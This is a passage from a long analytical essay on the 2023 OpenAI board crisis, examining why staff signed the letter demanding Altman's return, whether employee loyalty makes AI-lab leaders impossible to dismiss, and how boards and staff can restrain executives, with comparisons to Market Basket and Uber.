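Murati and Sutskever both gave this reason. Murati said that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to WSOC-TV, Sutskever testified that he thought the company would have been destroyed if he had not changed sides, and called his decision "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. The letter's timing is also consistent with this reason, since it appeared after the board had named a second interim chief executive in three days and dozens of employees had announced their resignations in response.

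These statements are more direct evidence of attachment to the company than of commitment to its mission. Sutskever told the court he was worried about a company he had worked hard to create and "cared very much about". He also thought its destruction would harm the mission, so he probably had both motives. For most of the staff, there is no testimony that would help separate the two motives.

The fear of collapse was also partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI still had its models, its computers and Microsoft's investment. It was in danger mainly because its people might leave, so each new signature gave the next employee a better reason to sign. By Monday afternoon, a researcher could be right that only Altman's return would save the company, even though it might have survived without him if everyone had stayed calm on Saturday.

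A signature on the letter does not necessarily show loyalty to Altman himself. An employee who would have worked happily for Murati might still have signed once it was clear that too many colleagues would work only for Altman.

### The tender offer

OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares in a tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The Information reported that the sale was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to go ahead, or expected a lower price. That night the sale appeared safe again because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

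If the chance to sell shares was the main motive for signing, eligible employees should have signed more readily than recent recruits with nothing to sell. They should also have dropped the threat if the board and Thrive had guaranteed the sale without Altman.

There is little public evidence on either point. Since 97% of staff had signed by Monday night, many recent recruits must have signed. The tender offer cannot have been an immediate reason for them, but they may have expected to sell in a later one.

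If almost everyone had carried out the threat and gone to Microsoft, employees with large stakes in OpenAI would also have lost most of the value of those stakes, unless Microsoft had compensated them. A financially motivated employee would therefore have wanted to make the threat but not carry it out.

An employee who stood to gain money from Altman's return would have had only a weak financial reason to sign the letter. Suppose she would gain $2 million if he returned, and her signature raised the chance of that by one in ten thousand. Signing would be worth $200 to her. That might be enough if signing had no downside, but a little sympathy for the board or dislike of threats could outweigh it. Money better explains why so few employees wanted to resist the letter than why others took the trouble to sign it.

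Sutskever is the only signer whom lawyers are known to have questioned closely about financial motives. He said that on the Saturday he was not concerned about losing his equity, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. His earlier vote to remove Altman is better evidence than his answer, since someone who cared mainly about the value of his shares would have been unlikely to start the crisis. We can infer little from his case about the motives of other signers, such as an engineer who hoped to sell shares to buy a house.

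### The board's silence about its reasons

The signers complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. If the lack of written evidence made people sign, then those who knew the evidence should have been less likely to sign, and publishing it should have reduced the number of signers.

The directors had written evidence. Sutskever had sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo about Altman, mostly screenshots from Murati, and a similar memo about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear".

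This secrecy made the dismissal possible, since Altman would have learned the board's reasons if staff had known them beforehand. But it weakened the dismissal afterwards, when hundreds of employees had to decide whether to trust directors most of them hardly knew over an executive they worked for.

In May 2024, Toner gave a fuller account, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed it about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had reported what she called psychological abuse. In her 2026 testimony, she said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that many small interactions had made her doubt whether she could trust what he told the board.

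In their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that an employee took McCauley aside after a board meeting to ask whether she knew about a "breach" in India (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

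Such evidence might not have changed many minds. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the documents contained no single conclusive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of incidents that people might dismiss one at a time. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati for much of his information and had not checked it with the other people involved. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. If the directors had published the memo, Altman's supporters could have attacked its weakest claims.

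The board's silence also cannot explain why Murati and Sutskever signed, since they had supplied or written most of the evidence. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, which suggests that even she thought the material she had provided was not enough to support Altman's dismissal.

OpenAI's reply rests largely on the outside investigation that Altman had agreed to. The law firm WilmerHale conducted it and concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board. Taylor, who still chairs the board, testified in 2026 that Altman had done a great job and had been "forthright with me and the other board members".

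The investigation is hard for outsiders to assess because it produced no written report. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that the lack of a report had shocked them. Altman said he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge called this claim "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors thought doubts about the investigation might make another one necessary. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

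WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to dismiss him, which leaves open whether the board could reasonably have chosen to. The finding came four months after the letter, so it cannot have influenced anyone who signed.

### Pressure from colleagues

An employee might also have signed because the people around her were signing. If this was common, close-knit teams should have signed together, and fewer people would have supported the letter in a secret ballot than signed it.

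People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that staff had increasingly pushed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. He was a special case because his change of side mattered more than anyone else's. An ordinary engineer would have faced less direct persuasion, but she could see that Murati and other senior managers had already signed, and she might have found it hard to explain to her own manager why she had not.

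Many staff also posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media, and one researcher wrote that everyone at the company was united and that this was "not a civil war", The Guardian reported. An employee with doubts who read these posts would probably have thought she was almost alone, even if several colleagues sitting nearby had the same doubts.

Some of the organising came from outside the company. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he set up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house. He recalled telling people there to relax because "whatever's gonna happen is gonna happen", but also said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. This means the letter was not simply a spontaneous reaction among colleagues, though it does not prove that Altman or his allies recruited signers.

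Peer pressure cannot explain every signature, because somebody had to sign first. It also works best on people who are undecided, so an employee who mildly preferred Altman would have needed far less pressure to sign than one who thought he was dangerous.

### Fear of reprisal

Employees may have worried about what would happen to them if they did not sign and Altman returned. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support him. She was a target of the letter and had a motive to believe that people had signed it unwillingly, so her statement needs corroboration from staff.

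There is some evidence that people close to Altman had such fears. One section of Sutskever's memo was headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman told Murati during his absence that his team was researching her and others responsible for his removal. Altman said he did not remember saying this.

They also described a call that Josh Kushner, an ally of Altman's who runs Thrive Capital, made to Murati after she had left to start her own company. He reportedly said he was "concerned about" her "reputation". Kushner's representative said the account lacked context, and Altman said he had been unaware of the call. The call came too late to have influenced anyone in November 2023, but it is relevant to whether such fears were reasonable.

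Signing the letter was less risky than not signing, so a cautious employee with no opinion about Altman had reason to sign. If Altman won, he would be in charge of everyone who had refused to support him, but the board, if it won, could hardly punish the 747 people who had opposed it, because it would badly need them. Microsoft's offer made the difference in risk larger, because Altman might have become the employees' boss there even if he never returned to OpenAI.

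However, Murati had more cause than most to be afraid, and the reason she gave the court was the risk that the company would fall apart. She now runs a competitor, so she has less to lose by accusing Altman than his employees do.

The 23 people who had not signed by Monday night could help to show whether staff had reason to fear not signing. If they were later promoted and paid like their colleagues, the fear was probably exaggerated. But not all of them necessarily opposed Altman. Some may have been on leave, or on a visa that made it risky to threaten to resign.

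### Why the number of signatures does not measure loyalty

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why groups of similar people can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before they will. Someone with a threshold of zero acts even if nobody else does, while someone with a threshold of 50% waits until half the group has acted.

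Suppose that in each of two companies, 10% of the staff would sign a letter supporting their leader whatever anyone else did. Everyone else has a threshold, the share of staff who must sign before they will. In the first company, these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 90%. Once the first 10% have signed, everyone with a threshold of up to 10% joins them, bringing the total to 20%. People with thresholds between 10% and 20% then sign, bringing it to 30%, and so on until everyone has signed.

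In the second company, the thresholds of the other 90% range from 20% to 100%. The same 10% sign, but that is below everyone else's threshold, so no one else signs.

The two companies have equal numbers of unconditional supporters, but every employee signs the letter at the first, while the letter fails embarrassingly at the second. Signature counts can even rank companies in the wrong order of devotion to their leaders. If a third company had 60% unconditional supporters and 40% who would never sign, its letter would get fewer signatures than the first company's, even though six times as many people were devoted to the leader.

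An outside event can also change how many people sign without changing anyone's loyalty. Suppose a large competitor guarantees jobs to everyone at the second company, and this lowers each undecided person's threshold by 20 percentage points. The thresholds now run from 0 to 80%, and the share who sign rises from 10% to 100%. Microsoft's offer may have had a similar effect at OpenAI, because it made signing much less risky.

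The number of signatures on the OpenAI letter rose from about 500 to 747 within a day, as the model predicts. It would probably also have risen if everyone had decided independently, since people needed time to wake up and read the letter. Nobody has measured the thresholds of OpenAI's staff, so the model shows only that a nearly unanimous letter could have started with a few committed people.

Even the first signers were not necessarily loyal to Altman. One person might have signed without waiting for others because she admired him, another because she thought the mission depended on the company, and a third because she had shares to sell. Someone who waited until half the staff had signed might have feared reprisal, or might have seen no point in signing a letter that would fail.

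Because nearly everyone signed the letter, a signature is very little evidence of any one person's loyalty, whether or not Granovetter's model applies. Suppose 385 of OpenAI's 770 employees were more loyal to Altman than to the mission, and all of them signed. The other 362 of the 747 signatures would then have come from employees who were not. A randomly chosen signer would have about a 52% chance of being more loyal to Altman, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen employee. If half the staff were loyal to Altman in this sense, 52% is the highest the figure could be, because it assumes that all of them signed.

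### What can be said about motives

The letter is good evidence that the board could not sustain its decision to remove Altman that week, and that nearly all the staff were willing to sign a threat to resign. It is much weaker evidence of why they signed. The three researchers who resigned on the Friday are the most likely to have acted out of loyalty to a leader, because they left before there was a crowd to join. If their testimony is accurate, Murati and Sutskever probably signed mainly to save the company, but they were not typical of the staff, since both knew the case against Altman in detail.

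Most of the others seem more likely to have signed for a mixture of reasons than for any single one. An engineer could have liked Altman moderately, worried about the company, hoped to sell some shares and heard nothing from the board to make her hesitate. She could have signed without feeling strongly about any of these. No one knows what percentage of the staff signed out of devotion to Altman.

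OpenAI could narrow down the explanations with records it presumably still has. It could compare how soon employees signed, depending on whether they were eligible for the tender offer or had been hired too recently to take part. A large difference would suggest that money was a motive. Signers could also be asked in an anonymous survey whether they would have done the same for Murati if the board had dismissed her instead. Their memories would be unreliable after three years, but their answers would still be better evidence of loyalty to Altman than the 747 signatures.

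## Does staff loyalty make a leader impossible to dismiss?

OpenAI's board gave way within five days in November 2023, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If the same thing would happen at any lab with a popular leader, boards in this industry have formal removal power and little else. The argument for that conclusion has five premises:

1. A board oversees a leader only if it can credibly dismiss that leader.
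2. Much of a lab's value lies in staff who are free to leave.
3. Enough of them would follow a dismissed leader.
4. Someone would fund and equip them.
5. The board is unwilling to destroy the lab.

If premises 2 to 5 are all true, the board cannot credibly threaten to dismiss the leader, because he knows that dismissing him would do more damage than the directors are willing to accept. If premise 1 is also true, the board cannot oversee him at all. But most of these premises can be partly true. For example, the board is in a much stronger position if departing staff would take a tenth of the lab's value with them than if they would take most of it.

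### Oversight without dismissal

Boards do most of their work without threatening anyone's job. They ask for information, set up committees, approve budgets and set the chief executive's pay. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without removing Altman. A chief executive who values the board's good opinion, or worries about lawsuits, may cooperate even if he is sure the directors would never dismiss him.

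OpenAI's board cannot do much to discipline Altman by cutting his pay, because he is a billionaire with a small official salary. The average salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary was about $1.06 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). That is 13.7 times what Altman officially earns as chief executive, so his salary must be around $77,000.

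Gentler methods can also fail when a leader doubts that the board would ever dismiss him. A well-documented example is Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with more than 30,000 employees. Arthur T. Demoulas, a grandson of the founders and chief executive from 2008, told the directors that there was "only one boss in the company". In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the Delaware judgment on his dismissal, Laster (2026) described how his three sisters tried to change this. Together they held about 61% of the shares, and from 2019 they put three independent directors on the board, one after another.

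In August 2024 the three directors gave Demoulas a list of requests, including a budget, earlier notice of large property purchases, access to other managers and a succession plan. By January 2025 they thought he had made no progress. At that month's meeting he asked each director whether they would dismiss him despite the company's strong results. Two said they would, depending on the circumstances, and the third said he didn't know. After they removed him, the board began receiving information on time.

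So a board can oversee a leader who accepts oversight even if it cannot dismiss him. If he resists, oversight probably does depend on the threat of dismissal, and leaders who resist are the ones a board most needs to oversee.

### What staff can take with them

Most of the American labs' researchers work in California, where employers can do little to stop them joining a competitor. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids, with few exceptions, any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. This includes non-compete clauses, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival after leaving. *Section 16600.5* makes such clauses unenforceable wherever and whenever they were signed, and prohibits employers from trying to enforce them.

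The law is stricter with people who have not yet left. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, points out that employees owe duties to their employer while they work there. An executive who recruited colleagues for a rival before leaving could therefore be in legal trouble. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) describes how a California appeal court upheld an order against a company that had solicited another firm's executives, because the executives were on fixed-term contracts. A lab could put a few senior people on such contracts, but that would not stop a whole research team from leaving.

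Staff who leave a lab cannot lawfully take the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that the lab needs to run the model. They also leave behind the lab's computers and customer contracts. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A team that left would have to find computing power elsewhere, while Anthropic could keep selling access to Claude.

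That advantage would shrink with time. A lab that lost its researchers could keep selling its existing models for a while, as a publisher could keep selling its existing books after all its authors left, but AI models go out of date much faster than books. About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion also falls due by the end of 2030, regardless of who works there.

A lab also has to control the assets that departing staff leave behind. In 2023 OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers, and Fortune (2023) considered Microsoft's ability to withhold those computers stronger leverage than the investors' ability to withhold money. Microsoft was also offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, so it could have given computing power to the people who left and cut off those who stayed.

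### Whether enough of them would follow

The OpenAI letter was only a threat to leave, and most of the company's current staff joined after it was written. The company had about 770 employees then. It now has roughly 4,500, according to *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in July (Palazzolo, 2026). Even if all 770 had stayed, they would make up about 17% of the workforce.

OpenAI may well have more than 4,500 employees. The Financial Times had already used that figure in March, when it reported a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026*. Anthropic is of a similar size, with about 5,300 employees.

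Growth should make a nearly unanimous threat to quit less likely, because many of the newer employees work in sales or support and have probably never spoken to the chief executive. But if 300 of OpenAI's 4,500 people do the work that is hardest to replace, losing that 7% could do most of the damage of a mass resignation. Those 300 may also be as loyal as they were before the company grew. Anyone hired since 2023 chose to work for Altman knowing that the board had once dismissed him, and the people who distrusted him most have had three years to leave.

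A founder can have many supporters among the staff and still lose his job for good, as happened at the ride-hailing company Uber. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after five shareholders demanded it, according to Jenkins (2017), in *Nobody Cares About Uber More*. More than 1,000 employees then signed a petition for his return "in an operational role". According to Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*, they were nearly 10% of the workforce and had to log in with their work credentials to sign. Uber hired an outsider, Dara Khosrowshahi, that August. However, petitioning for someone's return is much milder than threatening to resign, and no competitor had offered jobs to everyone at Uber.

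### Who could take them in

Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff forced the board to act, according to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023). To repeat the offer today, Microsoft would have to extend it to nearly six times as many people.

Several companies could afford to hire a large part of a rival's staff. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, before its stock-market listing, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Hiring 1,000 people from OpenAI at $3.1 million a year each, the average for salary, shares and benefits at OpenAI's British subsidiary, would cost Anthropic $3.1 billion a year, less than 3% of that cash. OpenAI was advertising more than 800 jobs in late November, according to Business Today's *OpenAI has over 800 job openings*, though many would not suit a researcher.

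Computing power would be harder to find than money. A rival that hired 1,000 researchers at once would have to give them computers that its own researchers and customers were using. A new company would have to wait for suppliers to deliver computers.

The leader may be even harder to place at another lab. Labs hire from each other all the time, and OpenAI has recently taken sales and computing staff from SpaceX's AI units (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). But it is hard to imagine Anthropic giving Altman a division of his own. If he started a company and could not equip it quickly, his supporters might end up at four or five different labs. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected something like this in 2023, warning that OpenAI's failure would "scatter teams everywhere". OpenAI would lose just as many people if they scattered, but each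 would have less reason to go, because she would be leaving her colleagues without getting her leader back.

Staff can also defeat a board without an offer of jobs elsewhere. Market Basket's board had dismissed Demoulas once before, in June 2014, after another branch of the family won a majority. Employees walked out for weeks, though no rival had offered to hire the workforce. Customers boycotted the chain, many suppliers refused to fill orders, and eventually all the stores closed. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. Demoulas and his sisters then bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive.

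The argument can therefore work without its fourth premise if staff can stop work for longer than the company can bear. Well-paid researchers could hold out for many months. But a lab would keep earning money from its existing models with far fewer staff, whereas a supermarket needs people to open the doors every morning.

### Whether a board would accept the loss

An ordinary board answers to shareholders, so it would not knowingly risk losing most of the company's staff. Fortune (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors, which left the directors free to take that risk. Directors bound to a mission might even think it right to take it, for instance if they believed the leader was about to release a dangerous model and nobody else could stop him.

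Critics consider this reckless. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, thought the affair had set back AI as a whole. Hood, Hudson and Atkinson (2023), in *OpenAI’s Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt*, described it as a warning to start-ups that try to combine an altruistic vision with commercial realities. Employees and customers would have borne most of the loss from a decision that four directors had not explained.

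Letting the lab collapse might not serve its mission. If the staff rebuilt the same models at a company that no nonprofit controls, as OpenAI's staff might have done at Microsoft, the directors would have given up their influence and gained nothing. The mission might be better off if the staff went to labs with stricter safety rules. A mission-bound board therefore has to work out where people would go as well as how many would leave.

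If employees knew that a board was willing to lose the lab, it might never have to, because those with millions of dollars in shares would think hard before signing a threat to quit that the directors might let them carry out. But directors cannot easily convince employees in advance that they are willing. Three OpenAI directors held out on the Monday and were ready to test the threat, but they settled the next day.

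A board deciding whether to dismiss a leader should also count the people who will leave if it gives in to staff and keeps him. After Altman's return, Hetzner reported a warning from Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, that a brain drain could derail OpenAI because employees would have to choose between its commercial side and its original mission. He was partly right, since Sutskever, Murati and Schulman all left within a year, but the company kept growing.

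### How much harm a board can act on

In the earlier example of a lab worth 100, the expected loss in value from the leader's departure was 8 + 52*p*, where *p* is the chance that most of the senior researchers follow him. A board that cares only about the lab's value should dismiss him when it expects keeping him to reduce that value by more.

| Chance that the researchers follow | Harm above which dismissal is worthwhile |
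|---|---|
| 0% | 8 |
| 30% | 23.6 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 90% | 54.8 |
| 100% | 60 |

Suppose the leader has been hiding failed safety tests, and the directors expect keeping him to cost the lab 25 in lawsuits and lost customers. They should dismiss him if no researchers would leave with him. If the researchers were certain to leave, dismissing him would cost 35 more than it saved, so the board would keep him, and he could work this out just as easily as the directors.

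Loyalty of this kind does not make a leader impossible to dismiss, because a board would still have good reason to act on a fraud about to bankrupt the lab. But misconduct between 8 and 60 goes unchecked, and most of the misconduct a board is likely to come across probably falls in that range.

Doubt about the facts protects him further. If the directors think the allegations are only 50% likely to be true, the expected harm falls from 25 to 12.5, and they should act only if the chance of an exodus is below about 9%.

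Directors can also go wrong by judging incidents one at a time. Dismissing a leader can't undo harm he has already done, so that harm is a reason to dismiss him only as evidence of what he will do next. A board that expects three more incidents, each doing 20 units of harm, faces a total of 60. If it asks after each incident whether 20 units are enough to justify dismissal, it may never act. The former OpenAI directors' case against Altman was about a pattern of incidents like this.

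Two things can let a board dismiss a leader sooner. Unlike a board that considers only the company's value, a board with a mission also counts harm to people outside the lab. Staff may also be less willing to follow a leader once they know what he did. If news of the hidden tests cut the chance of an exodus from 90% to 30%, the harm needed to justify dismissal would fall from 54.8 to 23.6, so the directors could act on a harm of 25.

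### The dismissal that held

The directors of Market Basket removed Demoulas again in 2025, and this time he did not return. They had started preparing in January. One of them asked a friend of a sister whether he would serve as interim chief executive. Two of them asked a recently retired executive whether staff would walk out, and he said he doubted it.

In April the three directors heard from two people that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. They also learned that he had, without telling the board, paid employees a $15 million bonus in recognition of the events of 2014. They hired a law firm and three public relations firms, and had letters and press statements drafted. In May they formed an executive committee of only themselves, because they expected another director to tell Demoulas everything.

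On 28 May the directors suspended Demoulas on full pay, along with his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law, and gave their reasons to the press the same day. He fought back through a spokesperson, whose firm set up a website that published the directors' personal contact details. The directors also received death threats. Two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to rally employees, and the company had to get a court order against them. After a law firm's investigation and a failed mediation, the board dismissed Demoulas on 9 September. The court upheld the board's decision in April 2026, and he did not appeal. Laster found that the company was performing well without him.

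The two dismissals involved the same man and the same company, but they differed in more than the preparations. In 2014 the owners who had dismissed him were willing to sell, whereas in 2025 his sisters were not giving up control. Even before the directors had hired anyone, the retired executive doubted that a walkout would succeed, so staff may have become less willing to walk out again.

An AI lab could not safely copy all of this. The board of a supermarket chain can suspend the chief executive's closest allies and promote other managers, but at a lab those allies may be the best researchers, and suspending them could start the exodus the board was trying to prevent.

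### Preparing in secret

Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's approach was "a demonstrable mess". But its directors had a reason for telling few people about their plan, since Altman could have organised against them. A board that wants a dismissal to last has to prepare for it without giving the leader time to stop it.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law gives directors considerable freedom in how they dismiss a chief executive. According to Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Market Basket ruling, a board does not owe a chief executive advance warning, even if he is also a director and could have used it to block his removal. The board can form a committee that excludes a director who it reasonably thinks would leak, but it cannot actively deceive the chief executive. If he asks whether they plan to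 dismiss him, the directors can decline to answer, but they would be unwise to deny it.

A ready successor would have helped OpenAI's board more than almost anything else. The board named two interim chief executives in three days, and the first joined the campaign to bring Altman back. A successor whom researchers already trust can reduce the chance of an exodus. In the worked example, cutting that chance from 90% to 50% lowers the threshold from 54.8 to 34. But such a person usually works for the leader and may be a friend. A board can avoid approaching a candidate in secret by making succession planning routine, with a named deputy who is reviewed every year whether or not anything is wrong. One of Demoulas's sisters testified that he had told the board that "the best succession plan is no succession plan". A board that accepts this becomes more dependent on its leader.

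Explaining a dismissal to staff immediately requires less secrecy, since a few directors and lawyers can draft the statement on their own. A message to OpenAI's employees on the weekend after Altman's dismissal said the problem was a "breakdown in communications" and had nothing to do with safety, finances or malfeasance. Staff could reasonably have concluded that the reason was minor. A useful statement would describe two or three incidents that employees could check for themselves, without exposing the people who had complained.

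It should also leave out whatever the board cannot support. One Market Basket director told a newspaper that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather burn the company down than not be in charge. The director admitted at the trial that he had heard this second-hand and didn't know from whom. If the evidence is incomplete, the board can suspend the leader on full pay while outsiders investigate, as Market Basket's board did, though this gives the leader months to campaign.

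Telling investors and partners in advance is harder. The Market Basket directors had consulted the sisters, and the court accepted this because the directors still made their own decision. But a lab's largest partner may be closer to the chief executive than to the board, and could warn him or offer him a job. Calling the partner in the hour after the vote would be safer. The board could also secure the most important thing, computing power, years before with a contract that guarantees it for, say, six months after any change of chief executive.

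Apart from loyalty, employees may want a dismissed leader back to protect the value of their shares. A board can remove that reason by protecting the shares. About two-thirds of what OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its staff in 2025 was in shares, based on Infobae's figures. A board could promise that any planned tender offer will go ahead at the agreed price. If 1,000 researchers were each due to sell $1 million of shares and the investors backed out, the lab could buy the shares itself for $1 billion, which several labs could afford. The board of a listed company can't promise a share price, but it could offer extra shares to people who stay for a year. The lab would have to reward staying rather than charge people for leaving, because California now also restricts "stay-or-pay" terms (Vaquill AI, 2026).

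Directors who work out such a plan in the week before a dismissal have to involve finance staff and probably an outside investor, any of whom might tell the chief executive. They could avoid this by adopting a rule, when no dismissal is being considered, that tender offers continue through any change of leadership. A leader who did not expect to be dismissed would find it awkward to object.

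## When staff act against their leaders

OpenAI's staff could make the board back down in 2023 because they were free to leave, and the same freedom can restrain a chief executive. Labs compete hard for researchers, so a leader who wants to do something many of them think is wrong has to consider how many would leave.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how people respond to a declining organisation. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Parents unhappy with a school, for example, can move their child or campaign for a better head teacher. Moving the child is quick and needs nobody's agreement, but the head learns little about what went wrong. Campaigning gives the head more information but takes effort and often fails.

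A leader has more reason to listen to people who could leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But if leaving is very easy, few people will bother to complain first. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the state railway kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it. The customers who would have complained loudest sent their goods by road instead, and the railway could survive on public money without them.

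Hirschman argued that loyalty to an organisation makes people slower to leave, which gives them time to protest. It also makes their threats to quit more impressive, because they plainly don't want to go. Loyalty to the organisation's leader may work differently. An employee devoted to the chief executive will also put off leaving, but she will be reluctant to protest against him.

Hirschman also pointed out that people cannot fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A researcher who thinks her lab's next model is dangerous is no safer after she resigns. She may therefore stay and argue, or resign and keep arguing in public.

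### Who is left to object

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and its chief executive wants to release a model without finishing the tests. Twenty researchers are strong critics of his approach to safety, and each has a 60% chance of objecting. Thirty are mild critics with a 20% chance, and the other 50 are content, with a 2% chance. On average, 19 researchers will object.

Suppose 15 of the strong critics and five of the mild ones had resigned the year before, and the lab had replaced them with 20 people who are content. The table compares this with a case in which 20 people had left at random.

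| | Strong critics | Mild critics | Content | Expected objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 20 | 30 | 50 | 19 |
| Critics leave first | 5 | 25 | 70 | 9.4 |
| The same number leave at random | 16 | 24 | 60 | 15.6 |

When the critics leave first, a fifth of the staff is replaced but objections fall by half, even though nobody has changed their mind. The chief executive might sincerely believe that there are fewer objections because his decisions have improved. Objections could fall even further, because some mild critics will speak only if others do.

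Loyalty to the organisation can prevent part of this loss. If it had kept ten of the strong critics from leaving, about 15 people would object. But loyalty can also keep people quiet. If it cut the strong critics' chance of objecting from 60% to below about 21%, the chief executive would hear fewer objections than if those ten had left.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, told Fortune in 2024 that half of its AI safety staff had left within several months. His figure is not an official count. Fortune also reported that May that hundreds of people had joined OpenAI since the launch of ChatGPT, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had mostly come from AI research or safety. Salespeople may care about safety as much as anyone, but they are less likely to know whether the lab has skipped a safety test.

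### Threatening to leave

Around 2017, OpenAI executives reportedly dropped a plan that was popular among them because several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had shown executives ways to avoid an international arms race in AI. Greg Brockman instead suggested raising money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the idea was to put governments in a position where not funding OpenAI would seem dangerous. This account comes from Farrow and Marantz's investigation, as summarised in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*.

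Hedley believed that Altman worried more about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers. If he was right, the staff's freedom to leave stopped the plan when their arguments could not. OpenAI denies that anyone took such a plan seriously and says people only discussed high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. If that is true, there was little for the employees to stop. Farrow and Marantz had documents from the time as well as interviews, which makes their account more credible, though Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor.

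The employees' reported objection seems to have come from commitment to the mission. They wanted the executives to drop a plan that was hard to reconcile with benefiting all of humanity, and there is no sign that they wanted a different leader. However, they were not risking much, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no shares to lose and other companies were eager to hire AI researchers. The low risk made their threat believable, but it also made the threat weak evidence of how much they would have sacrificed for the mission.

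OpenAI employees protested again in 2026, when the company was far larger. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and their negotiations had failed. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting the same limits, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, retelling a report in The Atlantic. The letter appeared hours after Altman announced his own deal with the Pentagon.

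The signatures are poor evidence of loyalty to Dario Amodei, the rival chief executive who had made the signers' position famous. The signers still worked for Altman, and they were asking him to keep to limits he had publicly accepted. Earlier that week, he had said that OpenAI would refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons.

It is less clear that they were acting for OpenAI's mission, which is too broad to determine what an army may do with a model. They may also have agreed with Altman about the limits but disagreed about how to enforce them. OpenAI stressed that the Pentagon would run its models only in remote data centres, not on the weapons themselves. Anthropic had already rejected that compromise because it thought modern military systems blur the difference. Some of the signers may not have known about Altman's deal when they signed.

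The deal went ahead. About 2% of OpenAI's staff had signed, and unless the signers included people the company could not replace, losing all of them would have hurt it much less than losing a handful of researchers would have in 2017. The signers risked more than their predecessors, because many OpenAI employees now hold valuable shares and a chief executive could hold their opposition against them.

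Whether they should have succeeded is also debatable. Someone who thinks an elected government should decide how its armed forces use AI would see the letter as an attempt by a few employees to overrule that government. Staff who restrain a leader are not accountable to the public, so the value of doing so depends on their judgement.

### Leaving to found Anthropic

In late 2020 and early 2021 a group of senior employees gave up on changing OpenAI from within. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela, Clark and several others, and they founded Anthropic. Amodei had been compiling memos about Altman. According to Farrow and Marantz, quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), those memos and Ilya Sutskever's later ones together describe "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".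 Tech Brew reports that Amodei had concluded that Altman lied, and that Sutskever later reached the same conclusion.

The founders wanted to build advanced AI with more attention to safety, under leaders they trusted. They gave up senior jobs at a leading lab for a company with no product, although with their record they could expect interest from investors. Nobody has linked their departure to any change in how Altman ran OpenAI. Its main effect was to create a competitor with its own ideas about safety and governance.

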